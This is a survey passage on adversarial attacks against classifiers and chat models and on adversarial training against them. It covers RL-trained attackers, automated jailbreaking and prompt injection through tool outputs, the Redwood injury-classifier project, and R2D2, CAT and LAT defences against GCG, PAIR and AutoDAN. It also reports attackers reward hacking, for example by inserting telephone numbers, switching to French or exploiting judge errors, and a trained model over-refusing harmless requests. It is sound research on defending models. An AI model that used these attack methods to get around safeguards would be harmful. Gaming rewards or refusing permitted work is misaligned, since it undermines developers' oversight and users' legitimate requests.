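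The attack cut a classifier's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 89.95% to 18.5%. Before reinforcement learning, the same attacker lowered it only to about 56%. On news articles, accuracy fell from 89.11% to about 25%, compared with 59% before reinforcement learning. Three people labelled each of 100 successful attacks, and 94.6% of their answers matched the original label. They rated similarity to the original at 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3, so the rewrites were noticeably different but mostly kept the sentiment. Vijayaraghavan and Roy did not retrain the classifiers on these attacks.

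This attacker writes each text in full, but its reward falls with every departure from the original. It is therefore closer to the word-swapping attacks than to Ren and colleagues' generator.

### When a rewrite changes the right answer

Keeping the original label is harder in tasks where the answer describes the sentence itself. A dependency parser, for example, links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. Changing one word to turn "I am a writer" into "I fire a writer" also changes the correct links, so an attacker can't reuse the old answer.

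Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, used two other parsers as the judge. Call the parser under attack A and the reference parsers B and C, and let a(A, B) measure how far A and B agree on a sentence. The attack score is then

$$s = a(B,C) - a(A,B) - a(A,C)$$

If all three parsers agree completely, the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If B and C still agree completely but A matches each of them on only 70% of the words, the score rises to 1 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.4. The attacker therefore searches for sentences that B and C parse the same way but A parses differently.

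The attacker was again an encoder-decoder, first trained to fill in masked words. Its reward added two quality terms to the attack score. One penalised text to which GPT-2, a general language model, assigned low probability, and the other rewarded similarity in meaning to the original. The weights were 1 for the attack score, 0.001 for fluency and 100 for similarity. They differ so much because the scores have very different ranges. GPT-2's measure of improbability was about 170 for these sentences, which lowered the reward by only 0.17, while a drop of 0.01 in similarity lowered it by 1.

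Where B and C agreed, A made at least one error on 89.0% of the attacker's sentences, compared with 71.7% for a word-swapping attack and 40.7% for unmodified sentences. These rates are high partly because a single wrong link counts as an error. Human annotators checked 50 of the generated sentences and found errors in 72%. For a second task, tagging each word as a noun, verb and so on, the automatic figure was also 89.0%, but annotators found errors in only 52%. Many of the analyses counted as errors because they differed from those of the reference models were evidently correct.

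When Han and colleagues used two copies of one parser as the reference models B and C, the success rate according to annotators fell from 72% to 62%, and the sentences became less fluent. Two copies tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

As a defence, the researchers added 2,000 generated sentences to the parser's training data, using B and C's shared analysis as the correct answer. Accuracy on ordinary sentences rose from 95.42% to 95.63%. Adding 2,000 real news sentences, labelled in the same way, raised it to 95.51%, so about half of the small gain was possible without an attack. Over five further runs, accuracy remained about 0.08 percentage points higher with the generated sentences than with the real ones.

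The effect on robustness was smaller still. After retraining, the share of attacks that annotators judged successful fell from 72% to 70%. Han and colleagues reported this drop as highly significant, but in a sample of 50 sentences it is a difference of one sentence.

### Starting from a paraphraser

By 2024, researchers could start from much more capable language models. In *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, Kassem and Saad (2024) trained FLAN-T5, a pre-trained model that follows written instructions, to paraphrase. From 560,550 sentence pairs, they removed those that shared too many words or differed too much in meaning, which left 96,073. They then trained the paraphraser with reinforcement learning and called the method TPRL.

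Half of TPRL's reward was one minus the probability the classifier gave the correct label. The other half was mutual implication. A model estimates the probability that the original sentence implies the rewrite and the probability that the rewrite implies the original, and the score is their average. Kassem and Saad preferred this to similarity scores, which rate "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as close even though neither implies the other. A penalty for drifting from the original paraphraser kept the rewrites coherent. They discarded rewrites with a mutual implication score below 0.5 before using the rest for training.

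The TPRL experiments used five classifiers, on tasks that included film reviews, news topics and hate speech. The classifiers' average accuracy on TPRL's rewrites was between 35% and 42%. On rewrites from the same paraphraser without reinforcement learning, accuracy was between 63% and 90%, though for a narrower set of tasks. Reinforcement learning did not work against one hate-speech classifier, where the attacker's reward stayed very low throughout training.

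Kassem and Saad then trained new classifiers from scratch on the original data plus the filtered rewrites. Accuracy on TPRL's attacks rose by 3 to 13 points, to between 42% and 49%, so the classifiers still failed on more than half of them. Some of those failures were probably not errors, because some rewrites had changed the correct label. Annotators found that only 72% of the 36 film-review attacks they checked had kept the original sentiment. If that share held elsewhere, even a perfect classifier would score only about 72%. Accuracy on ordinary text rose by up to 2.8 points in 19 of the 23 combinations of classifier and task, and fell by up to 1.4 points in the other four.

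On film reviews, training a classifier on rewrites made to attack a different classifier often improved its ordinary accuracy, sometimes by more than training it on rewrites made to attack it. The classifiers may have shared some weaknesses, or any good set of varied paraphrases may help. In a few comparisons, paraphrases made without reinforcement learning improved ordinary accuracy just as much.

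### Refusing to pay for invalid attacks

A reward that adds up several scores lets an attacker make up for a poor score on one with a high score on another. Roth and colleagues tried to prevent this. Their attacker started from T5, an earlier language model, in a version already trained to paraphrase. A rewrite earned nothing unless it passed five checks:

- A language model had to put the chance that it contradicted the original below 20%.
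- Its embedding had to have a similarity of at least 0.8 to that of the original.
- Another model had to rate it as acceptable English.
- Its length had to be within 30 characters of the original's.
- It could not start or end with a phrase such as "nonetheless" unless the original did.

If a rewrite passed, the program multiplied the fall in the classifier's confidence by 35 and capped the result at 10. A fall of 0.2 earned 7, and anything above about 0.29 earned the maximum. A penalty again discouraged drift from the original paraphraser.

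The last two checks were added after early runs, in which the attacker learned to fool the sentiment classifier with very short fragments, or by softening a sentence with "although" and "nonetheless". It also tried adding telephone numbers, repeating "and" up to the maximum length, and switching to French halfway through. These are examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. Roth and colleagues blocked the two tricks they found most troublesome and left the others to the general checks.

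The trained attacker wrote 48 rewrites of each original, and the attack counted as a success if at least one passed the checks and fooled the classifier. It succeeded on 85.5% of Rotten Tomatoes snippets and 88.1% of financial news sentences, compared with 14.5% and 11.3% for the untrained paraphraser. These figures come from the paper's tables, but its running text gives 61.9% and 82.0% without explaining the difference. Under the same checks and with a similar number of queries, TextFooler succeeded on 67.7% and 50.9%. The strongest word-editing attack did better than the trained attacker, at 93.9% and 91.2%, but needed about 1,000 or more queries per text.

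Three annotators judged attacks on 41 of the financial sentences. By majority vote, 59% of the trained attacker's rewrites kept the original label, compared with 50% for the strongest word-editing attack and 100% for the untrained paraphraser. The checks therefore did not stop the attacker from changing the correct label in about two cases in five. The attacker also tended to insert the same phrases into many texts. Roth and colleagues did not test whether training on the attacks would make a classifier more robust, and such training might have done harm because so many of the labels were wrong.

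### Adding, multiplying or setting a threshold

How a designer combines the scores can determine which attack ranks highest. Suppose rewrite A fools the classifier with an attack score of 0.9 but has a similarity of only 0.4 to the original. Rewrite B has an attack score of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.9. An exact copy of the original has an attack score of 0.1 and a similarity of 1.0.

| How the reward combines the scores | Rewrite A | Rewrite B | Exact copy |
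|---|---|---|---|
| Attack score alone | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Attack score plus half the similarity | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Average of the two | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Product of the two | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Attack score if similarity is at least 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

A ranks higher on the attack score alone, although it has probably changed the meaning. Multiplying the two scores ranks B higher, 0.54 to 0.36. Adding them can rank either higher, depending on the weights. The second row uses Vijayaraghavan and Roy's weights for these two scores, without their spelling term, and the third uses Kassem and Saad's equal weights.

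Another weakness of averaging is that an attacker that finds no working attack can do fairly well by changing nothing. The copy gets 0.55, not far below the 0.65 for A. A product gives the copy almost no reward, but a product or a threshold can also leave a new attacker with rewards near zero for everything it tries, and so with little to learn from.

None of these formulas can correct a bad similarity score. If the scoring model gives "iPad" and "Laptop" a high similarity score, multiplying by that score carries the error into the reward.

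### Language models as targets

When the defender is a chat model, the attacker usually has no original text to stay close to. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before others do. A classifier trained to detect offensive language flagged tens of thousands of the chatbot's replies. The methods for writing questions ranged from prompting the attacker to training it with reinforcement learning, and some produced more varied or more difficult questions than others.

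Attackers trained with reinforcement learning found failures more reliably, but their attacks were less varied. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, describe these attackers as prone to mode collapse. Prompted attackers write varied questions but seldom succeed.

The collapse follows from the objective. The expected reward depends only on how well each text scores, and a fixed defender fails on the same text every time. Without a drift penalty, putting all the probability on a single best text is an optimal strategy. With a penalty of weight β, the ideal attacker gives each text x′ a probability proportional to

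$$\pi_0(x')\, e^{R(x')/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the starting model and R the reward. Take two texts that the starting model considers equally likely, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. If β is 0.1, the trained attacker writes the first about 2.7 times as often as the second. If β is 0.01, it writes the first about 22,000 times as often. A small difference in reward can thus eliminate an attack that works almost as well.

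One reliable attack may be enough to break into a system, but having only one seriously limits adversarial training, because a thousand versions of the same trick may teach the defender to refuse that trick and little else.

### Paying for variety

One remedy is to reward novelty directly. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) does this by penalising attacks that resemble earlier ones. Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI first had a language model list many different goals for an attacker, then trained the attacker to achieve whichever goal it was given.

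Each goal came with a question for judging whether an attack had succeeded. If the goal was to get instructions for embezzling money, a language model estimated the probability that the defender's reply explained in detail how to do it, and this probability became part of the attacker's reward. Each goal also came with a sample attack, which usually didn't work, and the attacker got a higher reward for staying fairly close to it. Because the samples differed from one another, this helped keep the attacks varied.

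Different goals can still lead to attacks in the same style, such as asking for a satirical newspaper article about each crime. The attacker therefore made five attempts at each goal during training, could see its earlier attempts, and received a bonus for trying something different. The bonus was one minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. If a new attack had similarities of 0.9 and 0.4 to two earlier ones, its bonus was 0.1.

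To reward new styles and not just new topics, the program removed the part of each embedding that described the goal, then compared attacks using what was left. For example, if an embedding were (3, 4) and the first direction represented the topic, removing it would leave (0, 4). In practice, the program calculated the topic directions from the embeddings of all the sample attacks in a batch.

The final reward multiplied the scores for success, closeness to the sample, novelty and brevity. Beutel and colleagues included brevity because the attacker could otherwise raise its novelty score by adding irrelevant text. They kept the brevity score at 0.5 or above so that a long attack would not lose its whole reward.

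They trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's chat model at the time. An automatic moderation system judged whether jailbreaks succeeded. They also trained one attacker on success alone, following Perez and colleagues, and another with the curiosity reward. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and two embedding-based measures of variety, where 0 means that all attacks are alike.

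| Attacker | Success | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, bonus for novelty | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Varied goals, bonus for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The attacker trained only on success almost always succeeded, but its attacks were nearly all the same. Giving the attacker varied goals made its attacks considerably more varied and lowered its success rate by 7 points. Adding a bonus for new styles increased variety further and lowered the success rate by another 10 points. No trained attacker produced attacks as varied as those of the prompted attacker. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between training runs, especially for the curiosity reward,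 whose success rate had a spread of 42 points over three runs. The measures of variety are also imperfect, since Beutel and colleagues found the curiosity attacks fairly uniform when they read them.

The attackers had also largely ignored their goals. When the judge scored replies on whether they fulfilled the particular goal, the success rate fell to 15% for the attacker with varied goals and to 3% for the two with a bonus. This was probably because the success score, the only part of the reward that used an average, gave equal weight to the goal and to the moderation system. An attacker could therefore get half of the score by drawing out any reply that the moderation system flagged. Beutel and colleagues noted that the two scores could be multiplied instead, but did not report trying it.

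Their other experiment, on prompt injection, avoided this problem. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from a source it shouldn't obey, such as a sentence hidden in a web page. The question attached to each goal was the only test of success, because no general classifier can recognise a successful injection. A reply in the style of a pirate, for example, is a failure only if the user didn't ask for one. The test used new goals, and the attackers, which had been trained on web pages, had to place their instructions in the output of software tools. Prompted attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while the trained attackers reached between 32% and 42% with nearly the same overall variety.

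All of these figures depend on automatic judges, and a trained attacker is good at exploiting a judge's mistakes. In one example from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, the attacker generated a question about how to tell whether a cat was a good friend. The toxicity classifier gave the chat model's polite reply, that cats can't be friends with humans, a score of 0.9871 out of 1. Human volunteers in the same paper tried to provoke toxic replies and never got a score above 0.5. The paper presents this as evidence that automatic attackers find failures people miss. It may also mean that the volunteers were looking for genuinely toxic replies, while the attacker had learned to elicit replies the classifier would label toxic.

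A chat model trained to avoid such replies would learn not to talk about cats. Beutel and colleagues saw some evidence that narrow questions about specific goals reduce this kind of error, but they considered the problem unsolved. GPT-4 Turbo stayed the same during their experiments, so a trick that worked once would keep working. They recommended using any such attacker in alternating rounds of attack and retraining, so that old tricks stop earning a reward.

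## 2019–2024: repeated rounds of attack and retraining

Alternating rounds of attack and retraining keep an attacker from relying on one trick. Each round has the same steps:

1. The attacker produces attacks on the current version of the defender.
2. A judge throws out the invalid attacks and decides which of the others succeeded.
3. The developer adds attacks to the training data, with the correct answers.
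4. The defender trains on the enlarged data.
5. The attacker adapts to the new version of the defender, and the next round begins.

Let s(j, k) be the share of attacks made against version j of the defender that succeed on version k. Suppose 90 of 100 attacks succeed on the original defender, version 0, but after a round of training only 5 of 100 from the same attacker succeed on version 1. Then s(0, 0) is 90% and s(0, 1) is 5%. The defender has clearly learned something, but the attacker has not yet adapted to version 1. The figure that matters is s(1, 1), the success rate after the attacker adapts, which could be 5% or 90% again.

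A single round therefore shows whether a defender can learn to resist one attacker's current output. It takes many rounds to see whether s(k, k) falls as k grows. Some attackers keep trying until something works, so their s(k, k) is always 100%. For these attackers, how long each success takes is the better measure.

### Two results from image classifiers

Two studies from 2019 seem to disagree about how well repeated attack and retraining works. In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers with StyleGAN, an image generator with separate controls for broad features, such as the furniture in a bedroom, and fine detail. Their program adjusted these controls until the classifier made a mistake, usually within 10 steps, with no limit on how far the pixels could change. The images stayed recognisable. Three people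 labelled each scene or object, and their majority label matched the intended one 99.2% of the time.

Poursaeed and colleagues then ran one round of training on images that had fooled the classifier quickly. Accuracy on adversarial test images rose from 0.0% to 78.4% for scenes and from 0.0% to 83.6% for faces. Accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly too, from 88.9% to 89.5% for scenes. The researchers concluded that adversarial training is an effective defence against their attack.

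The 0% is true almost by definition, since the program kept changing each image until the classifier got it wrong. The 78.4% is harder to interpret because the paper does not describe a new attack on the retrained classifier. If the test images came from the attack on the original classifier, then s(0, 1) was 21.6% and s(1, 1) is unknown.

Dunn and colleagues did measure s(k, k) in their 30-round experiment, and it was still above 80% at the end. In each round they reset the generator to its original state and trained it against the current classifier for 5,000 steps. They trained the classifier on the images from every round so far, which would come to 2.4 million digits by the end. They thought it unlikely that an attacker with this much freedom would run out of ways to fool the classifier.

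Another experiment in their paper explains much of the disagreement. They also trained a classifier against the attack by Song and colleagues, which searches among the images a generator can already produce, without changing its weights. The classifier learned to resist this attack within 300 training steps of 64 images each. The search could adapt to each new version of the classifier, but only within the range of one fixed generator, and the classifier learned to handle that range. Poursaeed and colleagues also kept their generator's weights fixed. Both results can be true because a classifier can learn to resist the images a fixed generator produces, while a generator that keeps training can move on to different kinds of images.

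One weakness of the 30-round result is that people had checked the labels only for attacks on other classifiers. In that check, one in five digits was mislabelled. If the same share of the later digits was mislabelled, and every one of those counted as a success, the true success rate would still be about 60%. But nobody checked whether the digits became more ambiguous in later rounds.

### Searching for rare and severe failures

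Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, had a particular reason to want unrestricted attacks. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research considered settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. Such a failure may be so rare that ordinary testing never produces it, or it may occur only on inputs unlike the training data. An attack that makes small edits to ordinary examples could easily miss it, so the researchers let their attackers write anything.

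"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" used fictional injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which must not introduce an injury. A classifier with 304 million parameters estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces one, and blocks the sentence if the estimate is above a threshold. An attack succeeds if a text contains such an injury and still gets past the classifier.

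The classifier first trained on 166,210 labelled snippets, based on fan fiction. Three rounds followed, each with a different kind of attack:

- Contractors wrote attacks by hand, which added 1,492 snippets.
- GPT-3, a general language model, paraphrased the handwritten attacks, which added 12,514 snippets.
- Contractors rewrote snippets with the help of a special tool, which added 4,904.

The tool used the gradient to highlight the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. This is similar to HotFlip, except that a person chose the edits and made sure the text still described an injury.

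People also labelled every snippet before the classifier trained on it. The researchers had kept only paraphrases that the classifier accepted as harmless, and labellers marked 21% of these as injurious. The classifier had evidently been right about many of the others, so an automatic loop that counted every accepted paraphrase as a failure would have trained the classifier to block harmless text.

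For the final tests, Ziegler and colleagues set the filter to block any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. At this threshold, the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, but raters liked the filtered stories almost as much as unfiltered ones. Even before adversarial training, the filter let through an injury only about 3 times in 100,000 outputs. Someone reading random outputs would have to read about 33,000 on average to find one, but a contractor with the rewriting tool could find one in 13 minutes.

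After the three rounds, the average time to find a failure had doubled:

| Attacker | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Contractor with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The researchers also tested each version of the classifier on attacks made against the other versions. The final version resisted attacks made against earlier versions (s(0, 3) was low), while attacks made against the final version worked nearly as well on the earlier ones (s(3, 0) was high). Training had apparently fixed old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

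Still, a filter that takes 26 minutes to break offers little protection against someone willing to spend a few hours. Ten doublings would turn 13 minutes into about 222 hours, but the experiment showed only one, and later ones might require far more training data. Performance on ordinary text did not change measurably. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in a random test set.

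### The later corrections

A few months later, Ziegler reassessed the project on the forum LessWrong, where he posted as dmz. dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, called the tone of the original announcement too positive and regretted giving a misleading impression. Adversarial training had neither reduced the failure rate on random text nor removed the worst failures. A colleague using the rewriting tool took around 40 minutes to produce a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough for the passage to get through.

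One likely reason was that the researchers had asked the contractors for text that still counted as injurious but got the lowest possible score. The easiest way to do this was to write a borderline case. In a typical one, a character hints that someone's throat was slit the day before. The classifier therefore trained mostly on hints, and its training data included few examples of bizarre but explicit violence.

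The model was also small, and it had not really learned the attacks it trained on. With the threshold at 50%, it classified more than 99% of the held-out rewrites as harmless, although labellers had marked most of them as injurious. The strict threshold of 0.2% had hidden this, because a score only had to rise from 0.1% to 0.3% for the filter to block a text.

A more general problem was that the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool. Many contractors found a simple tactic and kept using it. dmz suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs of these attacks, without necessarily getting better at recognising injuries. The doubled times can't show whether this was true, because the contractors in the final test worked in the same ways as those who had supplied the training data.

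This is also the main argument for running many small rounds. Suppose most attacks contain an odd phrase that contractors use to lower the score. After one update, the classifier may learn to distrust the phrase, and training on a single large batch would end there. If the contractors have to do without the phrase in later rounds, their attacks will look more like ordinary stories, and eventually the classifier will only be able to tell them apart from harmless text by recognising the injury.

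Small rounds are expensive when people write the attacks, and Ziegler and colleagues had tried to train a language model to write them instead. They had no automatic way to tell when a classifier was wrong, so they rewarded the attacker for texts on which two classifiers, trained on somewhat different data, strongly disagreed. But disagreement doesn't reveal which classifier is wrong, and often one of them had flagged a harmless text. The attacker also suffered from mode collapse.

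The researchers also saw a deeper obstacle. If a language model could reliably recognise injuries that the classifier missed, they could use it to build a better classifier. An automatic attacker therefore seems to need a source of correct answers that the defender lacks.

### A paraphraser against a detector

In some tasks, the correct label for an attack is known in advance. In *RADAR*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2023) trained a detector to distinguish AI-written text from human-written text, using a paraphraser as the attacker to make AI text look human. The paraphrased text was still AI-written even if its meaning changed, so the training loop needed no judge to label the attacks.

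Hu and colleagues took 160,000 documents from a collection of web pages and had a language model continue each one from its first 30 tokens, which gave them pairs of human and AI text. The paraphraser then rewrote the AI text, and its reward was the detector's estimated probability that the rewrite was human text. They added a small bonus for variety, but no reward for staying close to the original. The detector trained on the human text, the original AI text and the new paraphrases.

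These rounds were far smaller than those with human attackers. In each round, the program collected up to 256 examples, updated the paraphraser and then the detector, and cleared the stored examples. At 256 examples per round, one pass through the 160,000 documents takes 625 rounds. Training continued until the detector stopped improving on separate validation data.

Hu and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI text a higher AI score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table compares RADAR with the best of six existing detectors, averaged over four datasets and eight language models.

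| AI text in the test | RADAR | Best existing detector |
|---|---|---|
| Not paraphrased | 0.856 | 0.904 |
| Rewritten by RADAR's own paraphraser | 0.922 | 0.820 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.857 | 0.651 |

RADAR did slightly worse than the best existing detectors on text that had not been paraphrased. Paraphrasing greatly lowered the scores of most other detectors, and one fell from 0.887 to 0.198 on text from RADAR's paraphraser. A score that far below 0.5 means the detector usually rated the AI text as more human than the human text.

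The last row is the most informative because GPT-3.5-Turbo took no part in the training. It is a different and much more capable model than the paraphraser, so the detector had not merely memorised patterns in the paraphraser's output. But GPT-3.5-Turbo only followed a fixed instruction to make the wording sound more human, and it received no feedback from the detector. An attacker trained against the finished detector would be a harder test. Hu and colleagues thank two people for sending examples that weaken RADAR's detection, so some working attacks evidently remained.

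The comparison does not show how much the repeated rounds contributed. The existing detectors had not been trained against a paraphraser, and training a detector on one large batch of paraphrases might have produced some of the same improvement.

### An attacker that imitates its own successes

In *MART* (Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming), Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), most of them at Meta, applied the loop to a chat model for four rounds. The attacker and defender both started as LLaMA, a language model with 65 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a few thousand ordinary questions and answers. The researchers also wrote about 2,400 prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies, using about 1,700 to start the attacker off and keeping the rest for testing.

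MART trains its attacker only on successful attacks, without reinforcement learning. The attacker reads a prompt that worked in the previous round and writes a similar one. The defender answers it, and a reward model scores the answer for safety. If the answer is unsafe, MART trains the attacker to write the new prompt when it sees the old one. Reinforcement learning would also use the failed prompts, by making similar ones less likely.

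The defender learns from its own good answers. To enter the training data, an answer must score well for safety and meet a lower threshold for helpfulness, which a separate reward model measures. The helpfulness requirement is meant to prevent over-refusal. In one example, the defender's blunt refusal to write an insulting tweet scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the program left it out. An answer about avoiding tax, which explained that evasion is illegal and then listed legal ways to save money, scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness and was included.

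An attack that always succeeds is useless for training the defending model, because the model never produces a safe answer to imitate. To get around this, Ge and colleagues collected extra answers in the first round by adding a warning to the prompt to watch for unsafe requests. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each prompt and needed only one to be safe.

The table shows the violation rate, the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer according to the safety reward model.

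| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own test prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's test prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

On the researchers' own test prompts, the violation rate fell by 84.7%, and half of the original violations disappeared in the first round. Helpfulness on ordinary questions fell by 3–4% between the first and last rounds on one test set and barely changed on another. These questions were plainly harmless, so the results are weak evidence about whether the model had begun to refuse innocent requests that sound dangerous.

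Ge and colleagues used the same reward model to select the training data and measure the result, so the defender could have improved its score by learning to produce answers that this model rated highly. They therefore asked people to judge the answers too. On the researchers' own prompts, the violation rate in the human evaluation fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a real improvement of a little over half, but much smaller than the headline figure. The reward model's violation rate was higher than the human one before training and lower afterwards, as one would expect if the defender had partly learned to produce answers that the reward model favored. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained with thousands of human-written attacks, had a rate of 4.2% in the human evaluation.

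Ge and colleagues also tried other attackers in the same loop. A model that was given examples of attacks but never updated its weights found the fewest failures and improved the defender's safety least. GCG, which uses gradients to find a string of tokens to append to a request, was the strongest attack at first but became much less effective after one round of training. Its strings are ungrammatical and always come at the end of the request, which may have made them easy for the defender to recognise. Training on them improved safety only modestly on prompts in normal language. A rapid fall in one attack's success rate therefore doesn't always mean the model is safer against others.

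MART's attacker kept pace with the target model for two rounds and then fell behind. By the fourth round, only about one in ten of its new prompts succeeded, and Ge and colleagues stopped because collecting enough training data had become hard. They suggested that further progress would require other attack methods or human attackers. They also proposed extending the loop to whole conversations. *MTSA* (2025) later used several rounds of red-teaming in that setting, with MART as a baseline.

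Dunn and colleagues' generator, unlike MART's attacker, showed no sign of running out of successful attacks after 30 rounds. It started afresh each time and could move to any kind of image that fooled the classifier, whereas MART's attacker wrote variations on prompts that had already worked. As the defender learned to handle one family of prompts, the attacker had fewer successes to learn from, and its training did little to encourage different prompts. The reward model's mistakes may have made this worse, since any successful attack that it scored as safe was left out of the attacker's training data. When MART's attacker was finding almost no successful attacks, people still judged the defender's answers unsafe for about one in twelve of the test prompts that the researchers had written by hand, so working attacks remained.

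## 2024–2026: perturbation training for chat models

MART needed a second language model to write its attacks. Other researchers returned to making small changes to either the tokens of a prompt or the numbers that represent them inside the model. They first had to change the objective from that of methods such as FreeLB, which train a classifier to predict the same label when its input changes slightly. The new objective was for a chat model to refuse harmful requests however an attacker disguises them, and still answer harmless ones.

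Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, put both aims into one loss:

$$L = -\log p(s \mid x') \;-\; \log\big(1 - p(h \mid x')\big) \;-\; \log p(a \mid u)$$

Here x′ is a harmful request after the attack, s is a refusal, and h is the harmful reply the attack tries to produce. The first term falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and the second falls as the harmful reply becomes less likely. The second term is about 2.3 when the model gives h a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 when that probability is 0.1. The third term uses an ordinary request u and a good answer a. Without this term, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

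### Training on optimised token strings

HarmBench is a collection of 510 harmful tasks with a standard procedure for testing attacks on them. Mazeika and colleagues used it to compare 18 attacks and also introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which trains a model against the token strings that GCG appends to prompts. Generating one string takes about 20 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is too long to start afresh at every training step.

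R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 unfinished attacks. At each step it picks 8, improves them with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and trains the model on the results. Every 50 steps it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Over 500 steps, building 4,000 attacks from scratch would have taken about 1,300 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). The whole training run took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours.

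GCG succeeded on 5.9% of tasks against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target model's replies. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of 10, while a comparable model trained without R2D2 scored 6.5.

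The full loss was larger than that modest one suggested. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused a blunt request for bomb-making instructions but answered a polite one. The harmful training requests were mostly commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse commands.

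### Shifting the input embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT), which replaces the token strings with shifts of the input embeddings. CAT looks for shifts that make a particular harmful reply more likely, whereas FreeLB's only have to make the correct answer less likely. The size of each token's shift is capped at 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model.

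CAT's attack takes ten gradient steps, or 20 passes through the model. Xhonneux and colleagues put the number for R2D2 at 2,570 passes. One update of the model's weights took 3.2 seconds with CAT and 1,568 seconds with R2D2 on the same type of GPU.

CAT still needs ordinary conversations for the third term of the loss. A variant called CAPO does without them by comparing the model with its original version. Let m be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful reply, with the attack applied only to the new model. The loss is then

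$$\left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β at 0.25, the target for m is 2, so the odds of the refusal over the harmful reply should grow by a factor of about 7.4. The loss rises again if m overshoots the target, which discourages further drift towards refusal.

The researchers trained five small chat models and attacked them with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which generates readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. CAT made all five more robust on average, although PAIR still often succeeded against two of them. Phi-3-Mini, trained with CAPO, resisted every attack on 40 harmful requests, but a sample that small is still compatible with a true attack success rate of about 7%. When the researchers ran CAPO on another model without the shifts, robustness did not improve, so the gains came from training against the shifts.

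They also reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding shifts and its loss under GCG, and suggested that embedding shifts, which take less compute, could stand in for GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size would produce with only four data points, all from versions of one model. The correlation also doesn't cover attacks that reword the request.

### Shifting the internal activations

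Each layer of a language model passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. Latent adversarial training (LAT) shifts these activations instead of the input embeddings. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, suspected that fine-tuning often suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. Inner layers represent more abstract features than individual words, so a shift there might bring out a suppressed ability that no small change to the input would.

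The attack shifts the activations at four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit on the size of the shift at each layer. It changes only the activations that represent the prompt, and it pushes the model toward a given harmful reply. Training with an untargeted version, which only pushed the model away from the good reply, worked about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

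Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to embedding shifts and ordinary refusal training. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Attack success rate | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding shifts and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Starting the harmful reply for the model | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
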